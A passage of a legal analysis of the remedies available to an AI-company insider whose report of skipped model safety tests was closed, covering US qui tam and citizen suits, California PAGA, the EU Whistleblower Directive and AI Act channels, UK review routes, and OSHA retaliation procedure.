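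The government declined to join and then filed a statement supporting the companies' request to dismiss the case. The court dismissed it but allowed Jackson to try again with a new fraud theory. The government then joined the case to end it. It argued that her claims lacked merit, rested on "misinformation" and conflicted with public-health policy, and that the litigation would burden the FDA and two departments. The trial judge dismissed the case in August 2024 and barred Jackson, but not the government, from bringing the fraud claims again.

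On 13 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal. Willett (2026) wrote in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.* that whistleblowers may bring these suits, but "the claims remain the Government's to control". The court did not decide whether the trial data were sound. Jackson may still seek a rehearing because the court's formal mandate is not due until 4 January 2027, according to Pressecop24's German report *New Orleans* (2026).

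Jackson's experience suggests that a relator is least secure when the government has a stake in the product she criticises. The FDA had authorised the vaccine, and other agencies were buying it. A government that had built a popular service on an AI model could make the same arguments against an insider who said the developer had faked its tests, and under *Polansky* a judge would probably accept them. Since a 2018 directive known as the Granston memo, the department's policy has been to weed out qui tam cases that do not fit its priorities, according to ICD10monitor's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Government Dismissal of Cases Brought by Corporate Whistleblower*.

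### Are relators constitutional?

Article II of the US Constitution vests executive power in the president, requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and provides for the appointment of federal officers. Companies sued by relators have argued that a private person who enforces federal law without an appointment violates all three provisions. Justice Clarence Thomas, the only dissenter in *Polansky*, encouraged the argument in 2023, and Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the Court should consider it in a suitable case.

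Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, had sued her employer and related companies in 2019, alleging that they gave Medicare false diagnosis codes to increase their payments. The government declined to take over the case, and she pursued it alone for years. In September 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed it in the first ruling in the country that the act's qui tam provisions are unconstitutional. She reasoned that a relator wields significant government authority, like a special prosecutor, and holds a continuing "office of relator" that anyone can fill by filing a complaint. She wrote that such an officer needs an appointment, but that Zafirov had "appointed herself".

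In her appeal, Zafirov offered nearly a hundred historical examples of similar lawsuits, some involving the country's founders, and argued that Congress had amended the act repeatedly since 1863 without removing the provisions, according to Saul Ewing (2026). Four federal appeals courts had already rejected the argument about appointments. The government had declined her case, but it joined only to defend the law.

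On 1 September 2026, the Eleventh Circuit reversed Mizelle's ruling in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*. It did so on a narrower ground, explained by Branch (2026), that a relator is not an officer because she doesn't hold a continuing position. Her role ends with her case, she is paid once, and only if she wins, and no other relator can take over if she quits. Branch compared her to a surgeon whom the government paid per examination to assess people claiming pensions. The Supreme Court held in the 1870s that he was not an officer. An independent counsel is different because, when one resigns, a successor continues the same investigation.

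The ruling did not decide whether qui tam actions take executive power from the president or prevent him from supervising how the law is enforced. The court sent those questions back to Mizelle's court. Companies will probably keep raising both arguments, according to the National Law Review's *Zafirov Update* (2026). Other challenges are pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. A judge in Ohio has paused a case so that the Sixth Circuit can consider the issue, according to *Eleventh Circuit Hears Oral Argument In Landmark Constitutional Challenge* by Foley & Lardner, which represents the companies Zafirov sued.

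The strongest remaining objection is that the president does not control relators. Judge James Ho of the Fifth Circuit wrote in November 2025 that they "are neither appointed by, nor accountable to, the President", according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Ho Critiques Constitutionality of Whistleblower Lawsuits* (2025). *Polansky* answers much of this objection, because it lets the president's lawyers end almost any relator's case by giving a reasonable argument. The power that defeated Jackson may therefore be what keeps qui tam actions constitutional. A version in which the government could not dismiss the case, which whistleblowers would prefer, would be harder to defend in court.

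### What an AI insider would have to prove

An AI insider can bring a qui tam action today if her company obtained federal money by lying. The lie must be material, meaning it could affect the government's decision to pay. Suppose the evaluator's company sold its model to a federal agency under a contract that required the company to follow its published safety framework, and certified in its invoices that it had. The evaluator would have a plausible case if managers knew that the company had not run the tests the framework required.

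The closest precedents concern cybersecurity. The Justice Department says it is pursuing contractors that knowingly violate the cybersecurity requirements in their government contracts. These cases involve a technical promise that an insider can check but the buyer can't easily check. An AI developer's promise to test for dangerous abilities would be similar if it were in the contract.

Materiality would be the hardest part to prove. In *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government keeps paying in full after learning that a company broke a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. If the evaluator told the agency about the missing tests and the agency kept using the model, the company would argue that the tests never mattered to it.

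Most safety concerns would not get that far under the False Claims Act. A model that helps people make weapons may be dangerous even if nobody lied to the government about it, and a false claim in a published framework costs the government money only if the government paid because of that claim. The Fifth Circuit made this point when it rejected Jackson's separate retaliation claim. She had reported breaches of clinical trial rules without linking them to fraud, and the act "does not serve as a general vehicle for policing regulatory noncompliance" (quoted in Sheppard's *Fifth Circuit*, 2026). An AI insider who hopes to use the act should therefore mention the government contract as well as the missing test in her first report.

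Even a successful case would do little to affect the next release. A court can order the company to pay but not to run the tests, and the complaint might still be under seal four months later, when the evaluator's company releases its model. The lawsuit would be more useful for deterring companies with large government contracts.

California has its own False Claims Act for state and local money. A relator sends her complaint to the state Attorney General, the same official who closed the evaluator's file, but she can continue the case if he declines it. If the company had sold the untested model to a state agency on a false promise, the evaluator could pursue that claim without him, which she cannot do with her complaint under SB 53.

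### Citizen suits

Congress began adding citizen suits to environmental laws in 1970, partly because it doubted that regulators would enforce them consistently. Under the Clean Water Act, which is typical, anyone harmed by a company's violation of its pollution permit can sue, but must first notify the company, the EPA and the state, and then wait 60 days. Judges enforce such notice rules strictly. In *Hallstrom v. Tillamook County* (1989), dairy farmers had proved at trial that a neighbouring landfill was polluting their land, but the Supreme Court ordered their case dismissed because they had not notified the regulators in time.

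The notice gives the company a chance to comply and the regulator a chance to act. If the government sues the company first and is "diligently prosecuting" the case, the citizen can't bring her own, though she can join the government's if it is in federal court. She can still sue if the agency has only closed its file. The government can dismiss a qui tam action, but it can't dismiss her case because she sues in her own name. Penalties go to the Treasury, not to her, but she can recover her legal costs. That helps explain why environmental groups bring most of these suits.

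A company can try to trigger the bar itself. When Friends of the Earth gave notice that it would sue Laidlaw, whose waste plant had discharged too much mercury into a South Carolina river, Laidlaw asked the state to sue it first. Laidlaw's lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, and the two sides settled for $100,000 on the last day of the waiting period. A federal judge held that the state had not diligently prosecuted Laidlaw, let the group's suit proceed, and eventually imposed a penalty of $405,800.

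*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) is also the leading case on standing in citizen suits. The judge had found no proven harm to the river from the mercury, but the Supreme Court still allowed the suit because people who lived nearby had stopped swimming and fishing there out of reasonable concern about the discharges. A plaintiff must therefore show that the pollution affected her own life, but not that it harmed the environment. The Court had already held in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) that a statute's permission for "any person" to sue is not enough by itself.

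*Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998) is a worse precedent for AI whistleblowers because it concerned overdue reports. A Chicago manufacturer had failed for years to file required reports on its hazardous chemicals, and filed them after an environmental group gave notice that it intended to sue. The Court held that the group lacked standing because penalties paid to the Treasury would not make up for the late information. A developer that published an overdue safety report after receiving a notice could argue that the whistleblower lacked standing for the same reason.

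There is no citizen suit for AI safety, but AI companies are subject to environmental law. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, notified the company xAI that it intended to sue under the Clean Air Act over the gas turbines that powered xAI's data centre in Memphis. An insider who lived near such a site could sue over its emissions, and her inside knowledge might help prove the violation, but she could not use the suit to challenge the model trained there.

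### California's Private Attorneys General Act

California's Private Attorneys General Act, which took effect in 2004, lets an employee sue her employer for civil penalties that the state could have sought for Labor Code violations. Legislators passed it because the state had too few inspectors to enforce the code. The California Supreme Court has called these lawsuits a type of qui tam action. The dispute over Article II does not affect them because it concerns the federal government.

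The employee files a notice with the state's Labor and Workforce Development Agency and sends a copy to her employer. For violations listed in the act, the agency has 60 days to say whether it will investigate. If she has heard nothing after 65 days, she can sue. If the agency investigates and issues a citation, she cannot sue over the same violation. For violations not on the list, the employer has 33 days to fix the problem, and the employee can sue if it doesn't. The state receives 65 percent of the penalties and the affected employees share the rest.

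The act covers one part of SB 53, the whistleblower provisions, because legislators put them in the Labor Code. The act applies to breaches of that code generally, including those for which no other law sets a penalty. The duties to publish and follow a safety framework are in the Business and Professions Code, so an employee cannot use the act to enforce them. On a plain reading, a covered employee could sue if a frontier developer retaliated against her, made her sign an agreement that stopped her from reporting a catastrophic risk, or failed to provide the internal reporting channel. Because SB 53's provisions do not appear on the act's list, the employer would probably get its 33 days. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so courts have had little chance to test this reading.

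Since a reform in 2024, an employee has generally been able to sue under the act only over violations she suffered herself. The act also excludes most breaches of notice and posting requirements, so it probably doesn't cover a company's failure to tell staff about their rights under SB 53. A developer might argue that its duty to send monthly updates on an internal investigation is a notice requirement too. Many employees have also agreed to take disputes to arbitration, which can send an employee's own claim to an arbitrator while her claims for colleagues stay in court.

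The default penalty is $100 per employee for each pay period. If a developer had kept an unlawful gag clause in its contracts for a year, an employee paid every two weeks could claim $2,600 on her own behalf and keep $910 of it. For 200 covered employees, the total would be $520,000. That is a small sum for a large frontier developer, which would probably delete the clause within the 33 days and avoid the case. Deleting it would still help the evaluator's colleagues, who could then report what they know about the missing tests without fear of breaking a contract.

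## What can a complainant contest in the European Union and the United Kingdom?

If the evaluator worked in her company's Dublin office, EU law would require the authority that closed her report to give her reasons. If the authority took no adequate action within a few months, she could also go to the press with legal protection. She could not appeal against the closure, although EU law gives that right to people who object to the handling of their personal data and to businesses that accuse another company of breaking competition law. In the United Kingdom, a regulator would have to tell her less, but she would have a better chance of having a court review its decision.

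### The Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, required member states to meet its minimum standards through their own laws by December 2021. It covers breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety, the environment and data protection. It protects contractors, shareholders, trainees and job applicants as well as employees, so it reaches many people at an AI company whom SB 53 leaves out. It also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, which would weaken a developer's defence that it had followed the letter of a vague rule.

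Each state must name authorities to receive reports. An authority normally has to acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up diligently, and give the whistleblower feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. The directive defines feedback as information on what the authority has done or plans to do, which can include closing the file, and why. A closing letter without reasons, like the evaluator's, would therefore break the rules.

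EU member states may let their authorities close, with little work, reports of clearly minor breaches and repeat reports that add nothing meaningful, but the authority must still give reasons. An authority that lacks the power to deal with a report must forward it to one that has that power and tell the whistleblower, whereas the California Attorney General may choose whether to forward the evaluator's report. Member states also send the European Commission, the EU's executive, yearly figures on reports, investigations and their outcomes, if they hold them centrally.

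The directive doesn't give whistleblowers a right to appeal when an authority closes their case. It guarantees the accused company an effective remedy, a fair trial and access to its file, and it requires remedies for whistleblowers who suffer retaliation, but it leaves the quality of the investigation to the authority. Member states may give whistleblowers more rights. Under section 31 of Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act of 2023, disputes over a reporting office's decision to close a case go to the administrative courts. But claimants there normally have to show that the decision infringed one of their own rights, and it is hard to see which right an insider would rely on once the office had answered her and given reasons.

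### Going public after a closure

Article 15 of the directive partly makes up for the lack of an appeal. An insider who has reported to an authority may publish what she knows if "no appropriate action was taken" within the three or six months allowed for feedback. She doesn't have to wait if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public, for instance because the damage could be irreversible. The same applies if she reasonably thinks the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for example because it is colluding with the company. The US bill to protect AI insiders doesn't cover going public, and Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) propose adding similar conditions in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

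An insider is not automatically free to go public when an authority closes her report. According to the directive's preamble, whether an authority's action was appropriate depends on objective criteria, and closing a report about a clearly minor breach can be appropriate. An insider would have a good case for publishing if the authority closed the file without investigating. She would be taking a serious risk if it had interviewed the company, examined its records and found no breach, even if she had good reason to think the investigators were wrong.

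The rule for failed reports depends on whether the authority's action was in fact appropriate, but the rule for imminent danger depends only on whether the insider had reasonable grounds for her belief. If the missing tests concerned help with biological weapons, the evaluator might do better to rely on the imminent danger rule than on the closure of her complaint. She would have to explain why one missing test created a risk of irreversible damage, and a company that had run several related tests would dispute that.

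Article 15 could also bring the closure before a judge indirectly. If the company sued the insider for publishing confidential information, she would defend herself by arguing that the authority had failed to act appropriately, and the court would have to assess what the authority did. But the authority would not be a party to the case, and a ruling in her favour would not reopen its file.

### Reporting to the AI Office

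The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act applies directly in every member state. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and must assess and reduce systemic risks, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The evaluator's report would have a firmer basis than under SB 53, which mainly holds a company to its own framework. But a developer may use an approved code of practice to show that it complies, so there could still be disagreement about which tests the code required.

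The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, enforces these duties. The maximum fine for a model developer is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million, far more than SB 53 allows. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can also order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. An insider can alert the office to an approaching release, but the regulation gives her no right to apply for such an order.

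Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the act since 2 August 2026. The AI Office opened its reporting channel at the end of November 2025. The channel is for people with a professional connection to a developer, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can anonymously submit a report in any EU language, attach documents, and use a secure inbox to follow the report's progress and answer questions (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

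The office has promised to confirm receipt within seven days and to report the results of its investigation within three months, or six at most. It has also promised not to pass on identifying details without the whistleblower's consent. These commitments appear in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) by AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers and gave the office some advice on the channel. AIWI describes the confidentiality commitment as voluntary. The directive's deadlines bind national authorities, not the Commission, so an insider who had no answer after six months could probably complain that the office broke its promise, but not that it breached the directive.

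The evaluator could use this channel from California if her company sells its model in the EU. But according to AIWI, the directive protects her from retaliation only if EU law governs her employment contract. SB 53 does not protect reports to foreign regulators either, so her main protection would be anonymity.

### What the AI Act gives other complainants

The AI Office runs two more channels besides the one for insiders.

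| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? | What the complainant can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a developer | Breaches of the act by model developers, and by providers of AI systems that the office supervises | Yes | Progress updates, and a result within three to six months |
| General complaints tool (Article 85) | Anyone | AI systems under the office's exclusive supervision, but not model developers' duties | No | Notice if the complaint is outside the office's remit |
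| Channel for downstream providers (Article 89) | Companies that build AI systems on another company's model | Model developers' duties | No | A chance to comment before the Commission closes any formal proceedings that the complaint prompted |

Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to the authority that supervises an AI system, usually a national one. The authority must take the complaint into account and follow its own procedures, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 85*. The article sets no deadline for a decision and does not require reasons. The act's preamble, which Springlex reproduces, justifies these limits on the ground that EU and national law already provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has harmed. Those remedies do little for the evaluator, since no system has harmed her.

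She couldn't use the article for her own complaint anyway, because the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of model developers. She would have to complain about a product built on the model, such as a chatbot, and show that the product broke another part of the act.

Complaints about those excluded duties go through a channel reserved for downstream providers. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to explain why they qualify and to support their allegation. They are the only complainants under the act with a right to express their views before the Commission ends proceedings without a fine, and they have it only if their complaint led the Commission to open those proceedings. These procedural rules took effect on 10 August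 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Few companies may want to use this route. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that a downstream provider has to put its own name to an accusation against a supplier it depends on. It would be unwise for the evaluator to give her evidence to one of her company's customers so that the customer could complain. Telling a customer is neither an internal report nor a report to an authority, so she might lose the directive's protection.

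Under the procedural rules, the Commission may reopen proceedings if it closed them on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. An insider who learned that her company had given the Commission a false account of its testing could therefore supply evidence that would justify reopening them, but she could not require the Commission to do so.

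The rules could also let the developer identify the evaluator. When the Commission sends a developer its preliminary findings, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can see nearly everything in the Commission's file, usually without redactions. The rules treat anyone who voluntarily supplied documents as having agreed to this. The Commission can withhold or redact a document in exceptional circumstances, and the AI Office's promise about consent should also give some protection, but nobody has yet tested how these rules work together. Before sending a document, the evaluator should remove anything that identifies her, including details that only her team would know.

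### Could a whistleblower sue the Commission?

The AI Office is part of the Commission, so a challenge to its decisions goes to the EU courts in Luxembourg. A person can ask the General Court to annul a decision if it is addressed to her or concerns her directly and individually, and if it changes her legal position. The last condition is the obstacle for whistleblowers. Guido Strack, a Commission official, reported suspected irregularities to the EU's anti-fraud office and challenged its decision to close the investigation. In 2006 the court dismissed his case without examining the investigation, because the closure had not changed his legal position.

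An insider at an AI company would probably lose for the same reason. She could argue that the AI Act and the directive have since given whistleblowers a recognised place in enforcement, but the European Union describes their reports in the directive's preamble as an "upstream component" of enforcement that supplies authorities with information. This suggests that legislators saw whistleblowers as sources rather than parties. If the Commission closed proceedings, a downstream provider would be in a better position because it has a right to be heard before the decision.

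It is easier to complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies. EU citizens and residents can do so within two years without a lawyer, for example if the AI Office missed its own deadlines or gave no reasons. The Ombudsman has already taken up one complaint about the AI Act, in which a member of the European Parliament pointed to possible discrepancies between the act and the code of practice for general-purpose models, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Ombudsman's recommendations do not bind the Commission.

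### Full review in data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, gives complainants a right to go to court that the Whistleblower Directive does not. Anyone who believes an organisation has misused their personal data can complain to a national authority. They can challenge the authority's decision in court, and can also sue the authority if it has not told them about the progress or outcome of their complaint within three months.

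The authority in the German state of Hesse argued that this right was narrow. A court had released two people from their remaining debts after insolvency. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, kept a record of the release for three years, although the public insolvency register deleted it after six months. SCHUFA refused to delete the records, the authority sided with SCHUFA, and the two sued the authority. The authority told the court that a complaint was like a petition, so judges could check only whether it had dealt with the complaint and told the complainants the result.

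On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected that argument. It held that national judges must be able to examine all the relevant facts and law for themselves, and that SCHUFA could not keep the records for longer than the public register did. The court ruled on a second SCHUFA case the same day. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she complained to the same authority that SCHUFA would not explain her credit score. The authority declined to order an explanation. The court read the rules on automated decisions broadly enough to cover credit scores that lenders rely on heavily, which undercut the authority's position.

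Courts can fully review whether there was a violation, but they have much less power to review the authority's response to one. The Court said in the first SCHUFA case that judges may not replace the authority's choice of measure with their own, and may check only that the authority stayed within the limits of its discretion. It applied this in another case from Hesse, *TR v Land Hessen*, on 26 September 2024. A savings bank employee had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without authorisation. The bank disciplined her and got her written assurance that she had not copied the data or passed it on. The customer wanted the authority to fine the bank. The Court held that an authority need not use its corrective powers, even after finding a violation, if they aren't necessary to put things right. Exceptionally, it may decide not to use them when the organisation has already ended the violation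 and taken steps to prevent another.

This division works better for complainants than the D.C. Circuit's approach in the New Models case. Under the SCHUFA ruling, an authority that misreads the law cannot avoid correction by also saying that it has more urgent work. Even if the company isn't fined, the complainant may get a court's finding that it broke the law, which she can use elsewhere.

An AI insider can rely on these rights only for her own data. She could use them if the company had searched her private messages to find out who had talked to a regulator, or if it had trained a model on personal information about her. A missing safety test doesn't involve her data, so the authority would not have to treat her report of it as a complaint.

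### Reasoned rejections in competition law

EU competition law, which the Commission also enforces, gives complainants a more formal procedure. A person or company with a legitimate interest, such as a dealer whom a manufacturer has refused to supply, can lodge a complaint. If the Commission does not intend to act, it must explain why in writing and allow at least four weeks for a reply. The complainant can ask to see the documents behind this provisional view, apart from other companies' business secrets. If the complainant doesn't reply in time, the complaint lapses. If the complainant does reply but the Commission still doesn't intend to act, it must reject the complaint in a formal decision, which the complainant then has two months to ask the General Court to annul.

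*Automec v Commission* (1992), known as Automec II, sets out what the court will examine. BMW had not renewed its contract with Automec, an Italian car dealer. Automec complained to the Commission, which closed the case partly because Italian courts were already dealing with the dispute. The court upheld the closure. It held that the Commission does not have to investigate every complaint or decide whether there was a violation, and may give priority to cases that matter more to the EU as a whole. In setting priorities, the Commission can weigh how serious the alleged violation is for the common market, how likely the Commission is to prove it, and how much work that would take.

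The Commission must still carefully examine the facts and legal arguments that the complainant presents and give reasons that a court can check. The court will annul a rejection that rests on wrong facts, an error of law, a manifest error of judgment or a misuse of power.

Complainants sometimes win in court, but the regulator can then reject the complaint again. In 2004 a European association of independent watch repairers complained that luxury watchmakers refused to sell them spare parts. The Commission rejected the complaint in 2008, and two years later the General Court annulled the rejection, finding that the Commission had misjudged the market. The Commission opened proceedings, investigated further and rejected the complaint again in 2014. In 2017, 13 years after the complaint, the court upheld the second rejection. The repairers did get a much more thorough investigation, which Donald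 Greer could not obtain from the US Department of Labor.

Lawmakers could copy this procedure for AI insiders with fairly little change. The evaluator would see the office's reasons before it closed her file, and could answer a mistaken claim that another team had run the test. But part of the reasoning in *Automec* would transfer badly, because the court let the Commission turn the case away partly on the ground that Automec could sue BMW in an Italian court, and the evaluator cannot sue her company over a missing test.

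### Challenging a refusal in the United Kingdom

The UK has no counterpart to SB 53 or the AI Act, so an insider there would have to report a breach of a more general law. If the authority refused to act, she could apply for judicial review. English courts do not presume that a refusal to enforce is beyond review, and an applicant needs only a "sufficient interest", which campaign groups can often show. She must apply promptly, and within three months at the latest. She also needs the court's permission to proceed and may have to pay the authority's legal costs if she loses.

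Judges give prosecutors wide discretion, but they will set aside a refusal to prosecute if it follows an unlawful policy, departs from the prosecutor's own code, or is a decision no reasonable prosecutor could have made. Alton Manning died in a privately run prison in 1995 while officers were restraining him. An inquest jury found that he had been unlawfully killed, but prosecutors declined to charge anyone. His sisters challenged that decision, and in 2000 the High Court quashed it because the prosecutor had not dealt with important points in the evidence. The judges said that courts should intervene sparingly, but that the test should not be so strict that it denied citizens their only remedy.

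Courts are more reluctant to intervene when a government cites national security. In December 2006 the Serious Fraud Office stopped investigating alleged bribery in arms sales by BAE Systems to Saudi Arabia, after Saudi officials threatened to end cooperation against terrorism. Two campaign groups, Corner House Research and the Campaign Against Arms Trade, challenged the decision. They won in the High Court but lost in 2008 in the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Lord Bingham wrote that courts would disturb such decisions only in highly exceptional cases. A British authority that closed an AI case because the developer was important to national defence could expect similar treatment.

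UK regulators have wide discretion over complaints, even when they apply the same wording as their EU counterparts. Ben Delo, a businessman, complained to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, that a payments company had withheld some of his personal data. The commissioner concluded, without investigating further, that the company had probably complied. Delo argued that the law entitled him to a definite ruling. The Court of Appeal disagreed in October 2023, two months before the SCHUFA judgments. It held that the commissioner must receive and consider a complaint but has broad discretion over whether to investigate further, and how far. UK privacy law is derived from the EU's, but UK complainants can't get the full court review that is now available in the EU.

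### The Victims' Right to Review

Victims of crime in England and Wales have a cheaper alternative to judicial review. The Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most criminal cases, set up the Victims' Right to Review scheme in June 2013 in response to *R v Killick* (2011). In that case, prosecutors had decided not to charge a man with sexual offences and reversed the decision only after his accusers had complained for many months. The Court of Appeal said that victims have a right to ask for a review and should not need to go to court for one.

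A victim can use the scheme, without giving grounds or paying a fee, when prosecutors decide not to charge a suspect or when they drop the whole case. A prosecutor who had no part in the original decision reviews it first, and if the victim is still dissatisfied, a separate team considers the evidence afresh. In the scheme's first ten months, the service dealt with about 1,200 requests and overturned some 160 decisions, or roughly one in seven. Those 160 are a small share of the more than 100,000 decisions that victims could have challenged, but the one-in-seven rate shows that a second prosecutor often disagrees with the first. Petitioners to the US nuclear regulator have succeeded far less often.

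A successful review does not always revive the case. If prosecutors have already told a court that they will offer no evidence, the defendant is acquitted and the victim can receive only an explanation and an apology. Since June 2025, a pilot in the West Midlands has let victims of rape and other serious sexual offences ask for a review before prosecutors take that step. A regulator of AI models could similarly offer review before a model's release, since a later review would be too late to require the missing tests.

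The evaluator could not use the scheme, because it is only for people who say a crime harmed them. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, runs a similar scheme for its own decisions not to prosecute, with the same limit. British law lets a private person prosecute a crime, but the head of the Crown Prosecution Service can take over the prosecution and stop it. Leaving a dangerous model untested isn't a crime in itself, so the evaluator would first have to find an offence that covered the conduct.

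### Whom a British insider can tell

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers, including many contractors, who report a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to anyone's health or safety. A worker can report to her employer, to a lawyer when seeking advice, or to a "prescribed person", a body officially listed for particular subjects. If she reports to a prescribed person, she must reasonably believe that her report falls within the body's subjects and is substantially true. A danger counts even if nobody has broken the law, so she does not have to prove a violation.

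The list has no entry for the safety of AI models as such. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has the expertise to understand the evaluator's report, but it is a research organisation without power to enforce anything, and it was not set up to receive reports under the act. She would have to choose among regulators whose subjects overlap with her concern:

- The Health and Safety Executive takes reports of dangers to the public that arise from people's work. This is the closest match for a dangerous model, although the regulator may doubt that the danger is one for it to police.
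- The Competition and Markets Authority covers practices that harm consumers, and since April 2025 it has been able to fine companies up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover for misleading them. A false public claim about safety tests might qualify.
- The Information Commissioner covers misuse of personal data, and the Financial Conduct Authority covers misleading statements to investors in listed companies.
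- A member of Parliament can receive a report on any subject that falls to another body on the list, and can put questions to ministers, but cannot investigate the company.

Most of these bodies must publish each year how many reports they received from workers and what they did in response, without identifying anyone. The act doesn't require them to answer an individual worker or give her reasons.

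If a prescribed body closes the report, the worker may still be protected if she goes to the press. The act protects wider disclosure on stricter terms, including that she does not act for personal gain and that going public is reasonable in the circumstances. She can more easily qualify if she has already reported substantially the same information to her employer or a prescribed body. An employment tribunal judging whether she acted reasonably must consider what that body did about her earlier report, or could reasonably have been expected to do.

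## What happens when the dismissed complaint is about retaliation?

If the evaluator's company fires her after she writes to the California Attorney General, and an agency dismisses her complaint about the firing, she can usually take the dispute further. This is because her lost salary gives her standing and a judge can order the company to reinstate her. Courts can also decide the main question, why the company fired her, without telling a regulator how to spend its budget.

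The Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals within the US Department of Labor, treats retaliation complaints very differently from requests to enforce the law. Most of its cases concern retaliation. In May 2026 a woman asked it to review a letter from a department office refusing to investigate her allegations about H-2B visas, which are for temporary non-farm workers. She did not file the brief the board requested, and the board held that it had no power to review the matter, according to the Department of Labor's *Administrative Review Board Decisions*.

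### The aviation procedure

Congress has protected whistleblowers in private companies through laws for particular industries rather than a single law, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation complaints under 25 of them. Many of these laws use the procedure Congress wrote for aviation workers in 2000, 49 U.S.C. 42121(b). OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* contains the statute's text.

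An aircraft mechanic who believes his employer fired him for reporting a faulty part has 90 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor, who has delegated these cases to OSHA. OSHA must dismiss the complaint without an investigation unless he makes a preliminary case that his report was a "contributing factor" in the firing, meaning it played some part. It must also stop investigating if the employer proves by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have fired him anyway.

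If the complaint passes this screening, OSHA has 60 days to hear the employer's side, investigate and send both parties its findings. If it finds reasonable cause to believe the mechanic, it orders the employer to reinstate him with back pay, and the employer must take him back even while its objections are pending. Otherwise, OSHA dismisses the complaint.

The mechanic then has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing. Under the aviation rule in OSHA's *Objections to the findings and the preliminary order* (2002), the period starts when he receives the findings, and he must send his written objection to the department's chief administrative law judge. If nobody objects in time, the dismissal becomes the Secretary's final decision and no court can review it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) sets the same deadline for people who report corporate fraud.

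If he does object, an administrative law judge, a department official who runs trials, hears the case de novo, meaning from the start. The judge can't review OSHA's reasons for closing its investigation or send the file back for more work. The mechanic therefore avoids the problem that defeated Donald Greer, the veteran who wanted the Department of Labor to investigate his complaint more thoroughly. A poor investigation harms a worker's case much less when he can obtain the company's documents and question its managers under oath.

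A party that loses before the judge has ten business days to petition the Administrative Review Board. The petition must list every ruling the party disputes, because the board ordinarily treats omitted points as abandoned, according to the regulation on FindLaw. If the board does not accept the case within 30 days, the judge's decision stands. If the board accepts the case, it upholds the judge's findings of fact as long as substantial evidence supports them, so an appeal is mainly useful for correcting legal errors. The Secretary of Labor appoints the board's members and may review their decisions.

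The mechanic can then appeal to a federal court of appeals within 60 days of the final order. But the Department of Labor reports that federal courts have upheld the board in more than 95 percent of appealed cases over the past ten years. That figure covers all the board's work, including disputes over wages and visas, but it suggests that the hearing before the administrative law judge is the worker's best chance.

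By law, the department should issue a final order within 120 days of the end of the hearing, but in practice the procedure takes much longer. In its budget request for 2027, the department expected whistleblower cases and others in the same category to have been pending before its judges for 20 months in fiscal 2026 and 22 months in fiscal 2027. The board takes about another 12 months, so a mechanic who contests a dismissal as far as the board might wait nearly three years after objecting.

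The judges are slow partly because they also decide injury claims from civilian contractors on overseas military bases. They received about 1,500 of these claims in fiscal 2019 and more than 9,100 in fiscal 2024. The aviation law lets a worker ask a court to enforce any duty the law makes mandatory, such as issuing findings.

### Moving the case to a federal court

Congress has addressed such delays in several other statutes, though not in the aviation law, by adding a kick-out right, which lets a worker move a retaliation complaint to federal court when the agency has not decided it in time. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies, a worker can sue the employer in federal district court if the Secretary has not issued a final decision within 180 days. The court hears the case afresh, with a jury if either side wants one. Nuclear workers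 can also sue, but only after a year without a final decision.

Workers can still use this right after OSHA dismisses a complaint. Once the worker objects, the dismissal is no longer final, and because cases are pending before the department's judges for 20 months, the 180th day will nearly always come before a judge decides. Filing an objection is therefore an inexpensive way to reach a jury. Workers who report unsafe food or breaches of consumer finance law can get to court sooner, because they can sue within 90 days of receiving OSHA's written findings.

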